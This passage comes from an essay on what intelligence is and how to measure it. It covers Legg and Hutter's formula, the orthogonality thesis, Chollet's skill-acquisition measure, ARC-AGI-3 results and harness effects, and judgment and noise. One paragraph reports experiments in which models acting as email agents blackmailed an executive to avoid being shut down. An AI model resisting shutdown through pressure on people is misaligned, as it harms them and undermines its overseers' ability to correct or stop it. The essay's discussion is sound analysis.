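| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
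| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist scores slightly higher because the formula gives more weight to success in simpler environments, and the specialist has mastered the simplest. The formula gives no extra credit for breadth itself, which may be surprising in a measure of *general* intelligence.

Now suppose A is a coin game, B is a maze, and the reference machine had a short built-in command for tossing coins. On a machine with a short command for building mazes instead, A might take three bits and B two. The specialist's score falls to 0.125. The generalist still scores 0.244 and is now clearly ahead, although neither agent has changed.

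Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could depend on the machine. Changing machines can alter *K* only by a limited amount, because a translator program can make the new machine imitate the old one. A few extra bits hardly matter when you measure the complexity of a long string of digits, but *K* is in the exponent here, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

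Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They consider a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment, where the right first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. An agent that happens to begin with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is later. This applies even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but close to zero on one chosen so that its first action is wrong. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing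 nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but unnatural machines are hard to rule out because no one has found a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One attempt rated machines by how briefly they could imitate one another, but the ratings never converge. We could require that the chosen machine and some standard one be able to imitate each other with short programs, but then somebody has to choose the standard one. Even that might not help much. Leike and Hutter build a machine that needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. On this machine, AIXI will stick to almost any behavior we choose, as long as it expects a reward of at least 0.001 from continuing, because it expects to lose all future reward if it deviates. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*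 (2025) describes the problem as unsolved.

Leike and Hutter show that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. We therefore can't use that test to rank agents by intelligence without weighting the environments. If two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's from the first point where they differ. There is such an environment for the sleeping man too. This is a mathematical form of the stretched sense of "objective", in which whatever a system does, it does perfectly by some standard.

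So any ranking depends on a decision about which tasks count, and choosing a reference machine is one way of making that decision. This doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. In the example, the generalist's score stays the same however we reorder the three weights, while the specialist's depends entirely on which task comes first. No agent does equally well in all computable environments, but an agent that does well at most tasks on a reasonable list of those people care about will score well under many different weightings. This seems to be a better reason for valuing breadth than the one the formula gives.

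### Why nobody can compute it

Even with the machine fixed, the measure is incomputable because *K* is. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest that generates an environment, you have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running after a year, and no general method can tell which will eventually produce the environment and which will run forever. Finding a shorter program lowers the upper limit on *K*, but in general you can't know whether you've found the shortest. There are also infinitely many environments to try.

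Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check for every pattern, but the definition is still useful, and people test for the patterns they can think of. A practical test of intelligence might use a sample of environments and replace *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. They point to the C-test, which does this with letter sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has 12. When people took the test, the results were intuitively reasonable.

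### Whether the goals have to be its own

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent never chooses its final goal. People often seem to choose theirs, and some critics of AI think doing so is part of general intelligence.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* commentary that Daily Nous discusses, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They grant that today's language models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. Such an oracle would be intelligent, they argue, so a language model can be too. They add that intelligence and autonomy are easy to confuse because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

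Will Conner, in a comment on Daily Nous, finds this much too quick. He thinks it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, "form new goals in response to novel situations", and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, he says, language models aren't generally intelligent and couldn't become so even in principle. That last step assumes, without argument, that no language model could ever form a new goal. But he is right that the oracle example doesn't refute his claim, which was about *general* intelligence. The example shows at most that something can be intelligent without initiative.

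Whether AI systems meet Conner's condition depends on what he means by a "new goal". Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. If a coding agent has to fix a crash and decides on its own to write a tool for reproducing it, the agent has formed a new instrumental goal. If instrumental goals count, some AI systems already meet the condition. If Conner means new final goals, it's much less clear why general intelligence should need them. A surveyor whose employer sets all her assignments may be very good at unfamiliar problems.

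Another commenter, Andrew, asks whether AI systems were pursuing goals of their own in experiments where they apparently tried to blackmail their users. Somebody replies that there were no such experiments, only credulous news stories, and that a chatbot producing sentences about wanting freedom has not changed its goals. The reply is right that such sentences don't show a change of goals, but there were experiments. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models acting as email agents in simulated companies sometimes blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. These models went beyond talk and acted in a way that tended to keep them running, which nobody had asked for. This doesn't show that they had a new final goal, because, as Bostrom points out, staying in existence is useful for almost any goal that extends into the future. An agent may therefore have reason to protect itself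 whatever else it wants. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. In either case, the definition counts staying in operation as an objective if the behavior continues when the obstacles change.

The oracle has an objective too. It gives accurate answers, and would presumably give different ones if the facts were different, so its objective is accuracy. But it doesn't raise questions that nobody has asked it. If you ask for the quickest bus to a flat, it will name the bus, while a friend might add that the person you're visiting has moved. This limits the range of what it can do, because much useful work begins with noticing a problem. We can test for this limit without settling who owns the goal, by giving a system a broad assignment, such as keeping a small shop in business for a year, and seeing whether it finds the problems itself. Legg and Hutter's framework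 can't separate initiative from answering, because the agent and environment take turns and the environment always goes first, so every action is a response to a prompt.

### Measuring capacity without any goal

Some people define intelligence without reference to objectives. Choi's intelligence density, for instance, counts independent outputs per bit of description, regardless of what the outputs are for. Others define intelligence as the ability to predict. Leaving out objectives has some merit, since a chess master who is asleep or has given up the game hasn't lost her ability.

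Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without an objective, but they think its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Joseph Chen, who compares six definitions of intelligence, rates prediction highly but concludes that it isn't enough, because it doesn't explain how predictions connect with behavior. He adds the ability to benefit from predictions, and benefit is hard to describe without mentioning something the system is better off having. Even prediction alone has a standard of success, which is being right. Without any such standard, a measure of capacity can't distinguish a good answer from a merely different one.

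A sleeping chess master still counts as intelligent if intelligence is a capacity. She only has to be able to reach objectives when she has them or someone gives them to her.

### Good objectives and bad ones

A poisoner who studies his victim's habits, picks a substance that doctors rarely look for and arranges an alibi is using information to pursue an objective. The definition counts this as intelligent. If it required good objectives, we would have to call him stupid, even though his intelligence is what makes him dangerous.

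Bostrom states the general principle as the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible goals for a very intelligent machine include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and maximizing the number of paperclips. He allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. Defining intelligence as information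 processing in pursuit of objectives requires at most the weak version.

One source of support is David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that some desire is always necessary. If that is right, learning more facts can't by itself give an agent new final goals. Bostrom tries not to rely on this view. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, he argues, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures normally, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but the man could still be brilliant at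 planning how to get what he wants.

Some objections are about what minds are usually like. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be separated so cleanly, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what it learns depends on what it needs to flourish. The forum post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can no longer regard education as a way of making people morally better. Both may be right about people and other animals. But even if understanding and decency tend to go together in creatures like us, that wouldn't show that they have to, and the weak thesis is only that a mind can have one without the other.

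A more serious objection is that reason can evaluate ends as well as serve them. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, but deny that it holds for general intelligence, by which they mean the kind people have. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could wonder whether that was a good way to spend a life, and might then do something else. People regularly reconsider their goals in this way, often because two of them conflict. It is unclear why a machine that far exceeded us at thinking would be unable to do the same.

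Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could reconsider its final goal but usually wouldn't change it. A machine devoted to paperclips that considers protecting ecosystems instead would judge the two goals by its only criterion, which is how many paperclips each would lead to. It would therefore usually keep its current goal. If it switched because ecosystems were worth more by some deeper standard, then paperclips were never its final goal. It could still switch for instrumental reasons. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the first machine gives up its goal, and promises a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine switches at once because doing so leads to more paperclips.

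This is persuasive about a machine with a single, exact goal, but less so about people, who rarely start with one. Someone who wants to be a good parent has no scoring rule, and much of the difficulty is working out what being a good parent means for a particular child and family. A person can do that well or badly, and it looks like thinking. Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals is a symptom of confusion about what we really want, but that assumes we already have a definite answer for reasoning to uncover. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes counting working out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence in its own right, which would let a machine question its assignments.

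There may also be moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a possibility Häggström leaves open. Bostrom answers that an agent might plan perfectly yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths. This protects his thesis about planning but concedes something to Müller and Cannon, because such an agent would lack an ability that, on this view, people have.

The three-part definition is compatible with part of the objection. Clarifying a vague goal, or noticing that two goals conflict, is processing information toward an objective, so the definition already covers it. The remaining disagreement is about someone whose aims are clear and consistent but vile. Those who think reason evaluates ends will say he has made a mistake in reasoning. Under the definition he has not, and whether he lacks judgment depends on whether judgment covers ends as well as means.

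## Learning, reasoning and adaptation

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not have learned checkers. It processed and stored information and pursued an objective successfully, but many definitions of intelligence would exclude it because they also require the ability to learn, reason or adapt.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains why skill at chess misled people. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and whatever allowed her to learn it would have allowed her to learn many other things, so her skill is good evidence of a general ability. A chess program, however, plays well because programmers studied the game and wrote down a way of playing it. Chollet thinks that calling the program intelligent confuses the process of intelligence, which the programmers used to solve the problem, with its product, the program.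 *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) makes a similar point and adopts as an axiom that any intelligent information system can learn.

AI researchers have long complained that as soon as a computer can do something, critics decide that it never required thinking. If Chollet is right, the critics had a point, though they may not have been able to say what it was.

### Three abilities that can come apart

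Learning happens when experience causes a lasting change in what a system can do. Reasoning is using information a system already has to reach a conclusion that isn't explicit in it. Adaptation is changing behavior to keep reaching an objective when circumstances change.

Learning, reasoning and adaptation usually go together, but each can occur alone. A singer who memorizes an aria in a language she doesn't speak learns it without drawing conclusions from the words or adapting to any change. A program that solves sudoku by elimination reasons that if a row lacks only a 7, the empty cell must be a 7. But it doesn't learn, because it solves its thousandth puzzle the same way as its first, and it doesn't adapt if someone adds a rule about diagonals. The pupil of the eye adapts to sunlight without learning or reasoning, by narrowing to keep the light that reaches the retina within a useful range.

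The three-part definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or adaptation, but it comes close to requiring them when a system has to handle a wide range of tasks. Nobody can equip a system in advance with a separate skill for every task it might meet, so if it copes with many new ones, it must be reasoning or learning when it meets them. Reasoning is sometimes enough, as when someone solves an unfamiliar riddle at first sight. But when the relevant facts are hidden, learning is needed too. For example, you can't work out what an unlabeled switch does just by thinking about it. You have to press it and remember what happened.

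### Wang: too little knowledge and too little time

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system's knowledge is insufficient when it doesn't settle what the system should do, and its resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or memory to consider everything that might matter. The woman looking for her friend's flat has both problems, since she doesn't know the city and can't try every street before dark.

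Wang uses "adaptation" to mean adaptation driven by experience, so his definition includes learning but not the pupil's adjustment to light. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he observes that people often solve the same problem differently over time because they take into account what has happened to them since. A list-sorting program always handles the same list the same way. It already has all the knowledge it needs, and Wang notes that most people don't consider such a program intelligent.

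The definition also excludes some more impressive systems. Block's lookup table never lacks knowledge because it contains every reply in advance, and the theoretical agent AIXI never lacks resources because it has unlimited computing power. There is some sense in denying intelligence even to systems that would outperform everyone, because intelligence is partly a way of coping with limits, and a student who can look up every answer in the back of the book doesn't need to be good at algebra.

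Wang's definition fits experts less well. A dermatologist who recognizes a rash at a glance may not be adapting to anything at that moment, yet most people would call her diagnosis intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. That seems right, because a system that constantly revises its behavior without getting better at anything is adapting only in a very weak sense.

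### Chollet's measure, part by part

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. For a single task, the measure is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet multiplies this by the value we place on the task, averages over the system's possible courses of training, and then averages over the tasks in a chosen range.

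*Skill* is how well the system's solution performs, on average, in test situations after training. Chollet sets a skill threshold for each task to compare systems that reached the same level of skill.

*Priors* are what the system has before training begins. If the shortest program that performs the task well enough is 1,000 bits long, but you could write it in 800 bits by referring to things already built into the system, the system's priors for that task are 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to this figure.

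*Experience* is the relevant information in each training step that the learner doesn't yet have, summed over all steps and divided by the same 1,000 bits. Repeating a lesson adds experience if the learner missed most of it the first time, but not if they have already mastered it.

*Generalization difficulty* is how far a good solution differs from the simplest one that would have worked in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner has to label points on a line as true or false. Training shows that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the test point −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right. The difficulty is the share of the solution you would still have to write if you already had the system as built and the simplest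 program that did perfectly in training. It is zero when the test requires nothing new.

Suppose that Ada and Ben are learning a card game whose solution is 1,000 bits long, and that each already knows 200 bits of it from other games. The remaining 800 bits are eight tricks worth 100 bits each, and each lesson covers one trick. Ada absorbs every lesson the first time and finishes after eight. Ben takes in only 25 bits per lesson, so he needs each lesson four times and finishes after 32, but he ends up as good at the game as Ada.

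Ada's experience is 8 × 100 = 800 bits, or 0.8. For each trick, Ben's first lesson contains 100 bits he doesn't have, and the next three contain 75, 50 and 25. That makes 250 bits per trick and 2,000 in all, or 2.0. If generalization difficulty is 0.5 and skill and value are both 1, the scores are as follows. The last row is for a program whose author wrote the whole solution into it.

| Learner | Lessons | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
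|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 32 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Ready-made program | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben had four times as many lessons as Ada, but her score is only about 2.2 times his, because the formula counts new information instead of hours and both started with some knowledge. The ready-made program scores zero however well it plays, since nothing about the task was new to it, and Deep Blue was in much the same position.

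Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. Somebody also has to decide which tasks count. Chollet openly chooses the tasks people care about, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized and those tasks are the only range we can sensibly assess for now. He therefore rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds. He means his definition to be useful to researchers and doesn't claim it is the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiency is one sign of intelligence. There is good reason to share that doubt, since an elderly judge may now learn slowly but still reason superbly.

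### Does it matter how long the learning took?

Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues argue that current AI already has general intelligence, and they don't think this difference counts against their claim. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they argue that if two chess masters play equally well, it makes no difference that one took ten years to get there and the other took one year.

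Chollet had already rejected this kind of argument, writing that comparing the greatest skill two systems reach "does not constitute an intelligence comparison". Either master will do for a chess match tomorrow, but if you need someone by Friday to play a game invented this morning, the one who learned chess in a year would be the better choice. So Chen and colleagues are right that the two are equal at chess, but it doesn't follow that they are equally intelligent, especially if general intelligence includes competence at new tasks.

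AI models train on far more text than people take in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is at least 50,000 times as much and perhaps a million. Making the models bigger wouldn't close the gap. By one widely used formula for how performance depends on size and data, even an infinitely large model of the current kind would still need about a tenth of the data to do equally well.

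Chen and colleagues object that such comparisons ignore billions of years of evolutionary "pre-training". Patel replies that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to hold anything like the contents of a large model, so evolution probably gave us good ways of learning more than it gave us knowledge. If so, the objection is weak under Chollet's definition, which subtracts inborn knowledge to make comparisons fair but counts an inborn talent for learning as part of intelligence.

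Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to train on the whole internet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, quotes him as wanting one that is "much more compact than us and has read far less than us" yet learns and reasons much better. Patel gives a reason why AI companies may not need such a system. A person has to learn a job within one lifetime and can do only one job at a time, but a company can train a model once, very inefficiently, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. That is a good argument about what is profitable, but it is less convincing for jobs that regularly produce problems nobody could have trained for.

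Much of this dispute depends on what we count as the learner. In Chollet's 2019 scheme, the learner is the procedure that trains a neural network, and the finished network is only its product. By that standard, language models come from a very inefficient learner. But a finished model can also learn a new game during a single session. In that case the model itself is the learner, and everything it absorbed in training is prior knowledge. We judge adults the same way. If a woman learns a board game in ten minutes, we don't count her thirty years of experience against her unless she spent them playing similar games. So to test a finished model fairly, we need tasks that are new to it and to which very little prior knowledge is relevant.

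### The ARC tests

Chollet designed such a test in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", a set of assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with.

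*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports later results. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. A harder second version appeared in March 2025, and by the end of that year the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%.

By then the foundation had begun to suspect that models had seen too many puzzles of this kind. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses for those numbers. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on the solutions, so a high score may partly reflect practice.

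ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The instructions state that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. The player has to discover what the controls do, which shapes are obstacles and which are tools, and what completes a level, then plan how to do it. In a maze game called tu93, for example, the player has to work out that some of the shapes are guards and moving patrols. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The designers kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different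 from the 25 public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people who finished the same level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the project, treats this as a measure of learning efficiency, since a player who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. The formula squares the ratio of human actions to the model's, so a model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs twice as many as people do gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Time spent thinking does not affect the score.

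### How people did

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game once, without having seen it before. Half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each game. A typical person does much worse. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and completed 145, or about 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of the fourteen who played another did. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled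 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
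|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's experiment in July explains most of the difference between the last two columns. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple games. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. That left only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest parts instead of deleting them, the score on the public games nearly tripled and the model produced a sixth as much output.

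ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. With the standard harness, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Much of the model's effort under the standard harness seems to have gone into working out again what it had already understood.

### The model or the whole system

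The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the model's own, but both scores measure the model together with a harness. The two runs used the same weights, which can't play a game without software to show them the screen and carry information from one turn to the next. The lower score came from the standard harness, which retains little between turns.

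Harnesses warrant suspicion because people can put their own intelligence into them. Before the launch, the foundation tested one that a team at Duke University had built while working on three of the games. Claude Opus 4.6's score with this harness rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the builders had added priors that happened to suit some games, so the high score partly reflected their own intelligence.

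The adapted harness that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra is different. It preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, which would help with almost any long task, and it contains no strategies for these games. It is also closer to the conditions under which people played, since the human testers had no notepad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to whether AI can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. The 62.7% score is useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions, which is what ARC Prize designed the standard harness for. ARC Prize now reports both scores. To find out what AI can do, it seems best to measure the whole system and then check how much task-specific help the harness contains.

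### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

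This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they absorbed in training. But it doesn't give Bach what he asked for, because the score counts only actions within a game, not the trillions of words the model read beforehand. The scores also don't show how much developers practiced on similar games between March and September, though the private games make such practice less useful. Whatever a model learns about a game is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it.

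ARC Prize warned at the launch, and again in September, that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. Its main reason is that "any skill a human can" covers far more than these games do. The games all have the same narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end that the designers chose. A head teacher who takes over a struggling school can't restart the year to try a different timetable, and she gets no definite signal that she has succeeded.

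## What judgment is

People would usually say that a head teacher in that position needs good judgment, which Binet thought was nearly the whole of intelligence. But the word has several meanings, and two people can argue about whether a machine has judgment without noticing that they mean different things. *How Do Workers Develop Good Judgment in the AI Era?* (Duncan, 2026, *Harvard Business Review*) defines judgment as the capacity to make wise decisions under uncertainty, taking in quality, context, tradeoffs, consequences and ownership of one's choices. That is a fair list of what an employer hopes for, but it combines at least four different things.

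In all of them, someone reaches a conclusion or decision about a particular case that no available rule settles. Adding up a bill takes no judgment, because arithmetic settles it. The open question may be how things are or will turn out (estimation), whether a rule or description fits the case (application), or how much each outcome matters (weighing ends). Some philosophers also require the person deciding to care about getting it right and to answer for the result (answerable commitment).

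Suppose an 84-year-old man, thin and unsteady on his feet, has an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen. If it bursts, it will probably kill him. An operation could repair it but might kill him or leave him unable to live on his own. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate.

### Estimating something uncertain

Among other things, the surgeon needs to know how likely the man is to die from the operation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors had this kind of problem in mind in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which treats judgment as measurement "in which the instrument is a human mind". They say the aim of judgment is accuracy, as distinct from impressing or persuading other people, or taking a stand (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*). They also say that making accurate judgments isn't the same as having good judgment, so they don't claim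 to cover everything people mean by the word.

They place matters of judgment between matters of fact or computation, where competent people should agree, and matters of taste, where nobody expects agreement. On matters of judgment, people expect "bounded disagreement". Two good surgeons might put the man's risk at 6% and 10%, but one who put it at 90% would have made a mistake.

Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and noise is how much the judgments vary. To show the difference, Kahneman and colleagues suggest trying to mark off five ten-second intervals on a phone's stopwatch without looking at it. If your intervals average 9.4 seconds, your bias is −0.6 seconds, and the scatter around 9.4 is noise. The two combine in what they call the error equation:

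mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose 8% of patients like this man die within a month of the operation, and five surgeons examine him and estimate his risk separately.

| Surgeon | Estimate (%) | Error | Squared error | Distance from average estimate | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 | 4 | −6 | 36 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 14 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 4 |
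| E | 18 | 10 | 100 | 6 | 36 |
| Average | 12 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 16 |

The bias is 4 percentage points, and the noise is the square root of 16, also 4. The mean squared error is 16 + 16, or 32. Cutting either the bias or the noise from 4 to 2 would reduce it to 20, which is why Kahneman and his co-authors think organizations should take noise as seriously as bias. Surgeon A's optimism doesn't make up for surgeon E's pessimism, because a patient usually gets only one of them.

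If the hospital averaged the five estimates, it would get 12%, which removes the noise but leaves all of the bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 language models whose average forecast on 31 yes-or-no questions was about as accurate as that of 925 people. The models' forecasts leaned toward "yes", though, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share.

Noise has several sources. Some surgeons are gloomier than others about all patients, some are gloomier only about certain patients, such as smokers, and the same surgeon may give different figures on different days. Averaging two of your own guesses reduces only the day-to-day variation. Kahneman and his co-authors cite research in which asking yourself twice improved estimates about a tenth as much as asking someone else. Waiting before the second guess helps, because according to *Decision System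 Engineering* this variation makes up a fifth or more of a person's own error when the second guess comes immediately, and about half or more when it comes three weeks later.

An organization can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same realistic case to several people who do the same job. Kahneman calls this a noise audit. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak reports that executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was more like 55%.

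The error equation, unlike the audit, needs a true value. Kahneman and his co-authors say it doesn't apply to evaluative judgments, such as how long a sentence a crime deserves. Even the surgeon's 8% depends on how somebody decided which patients count as similar to this man, because he will either die or survive, and the 8% describes the group.

### Fitting rules to cases

Suppose the hospital's guideline is to repair any aneurysm wider than 5.5 centimeters if the patient is fit for surgery. The man's aneurysm measures 5.8 centimeters, so the decision depends on whether he is fit.

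Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), described the power of judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that rules can't replace it, because using them takes judgment. Applied to this patient, the argument is a regress:

1. To use the guideline, the surgeon has to decide whether this man is fit for surgery.
2. The hospital could give her another rule for deciding that. For example, a patient is fit if he can climb two flights of stairs without stopping.
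3. She then has to apply the stair rule. The man did get to the top without stopping, but he was hauling on the rail and his daughter had hold of his other arm.
4. The hospital could add a rule about rails and daughters, but that rule would have unclear cases too, and she would have to decide whether they fell under it.
5. So however many rules the hospital writes, at some point she has to apply one without a further rule for how to do it.

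Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practice but can't learn as a set of instructions. One of his examples was a physician who knows many excellent medical rules but misapplies them, either because he lacks the talent or hasn't had enough practice with real cases.

The regress does seem to show that judgment can't consist only of following rules, but it shows less about what else is needed. A thermostat applies the rule "start the boiler below 20 degrees" without needing another rule, because it is built to respond to the temperature. A surgeon who has seen a thousand old people and recognizes frailty at a glance may end the regress in a similar way, with a trained response instead of another instruction. If so, the last step requires only training, and Kant's argument doesn't by itself show that only people can take it.

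It helps explain why adding rules didn't fix the rule-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s. Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that might recommend putting an infected kidney in boiling water, since boiling kills the infection. Programmers could forbid that particular mistake, but each correction added another rigid rule.

Rules also reduce noise, so fitting a judgment to the case can conflict with being consistent. Kahneman's favorite success is the Apgar score, a short checklist for assessing newborns' health, which he says removes almost all noise among physicians. American judges complained that federal sentencing guidelines, which date from a 1984 law, kept them from doing their job. The guidelines became advisory in 2005, and Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier.

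The judges had a point, since a rigid table of sentences can miss something that matters about a defendant, and a noise audit wouldn't detect this. But good application means responding to differences between cases. If one judge would give a defendant one year and another would give the same defendant seven, the difference is noise, because it comes from the judges.

Aristotle's account of practical wisdom (*phronesis*), in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, partly resembles Kant's account of judgment. Like Kant, Aristotle uses a medical example. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy, and someone who knows only that chicken is good for you will do better. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which is why Aristotle thought a young person could be good at geometry but not yet practically wise.

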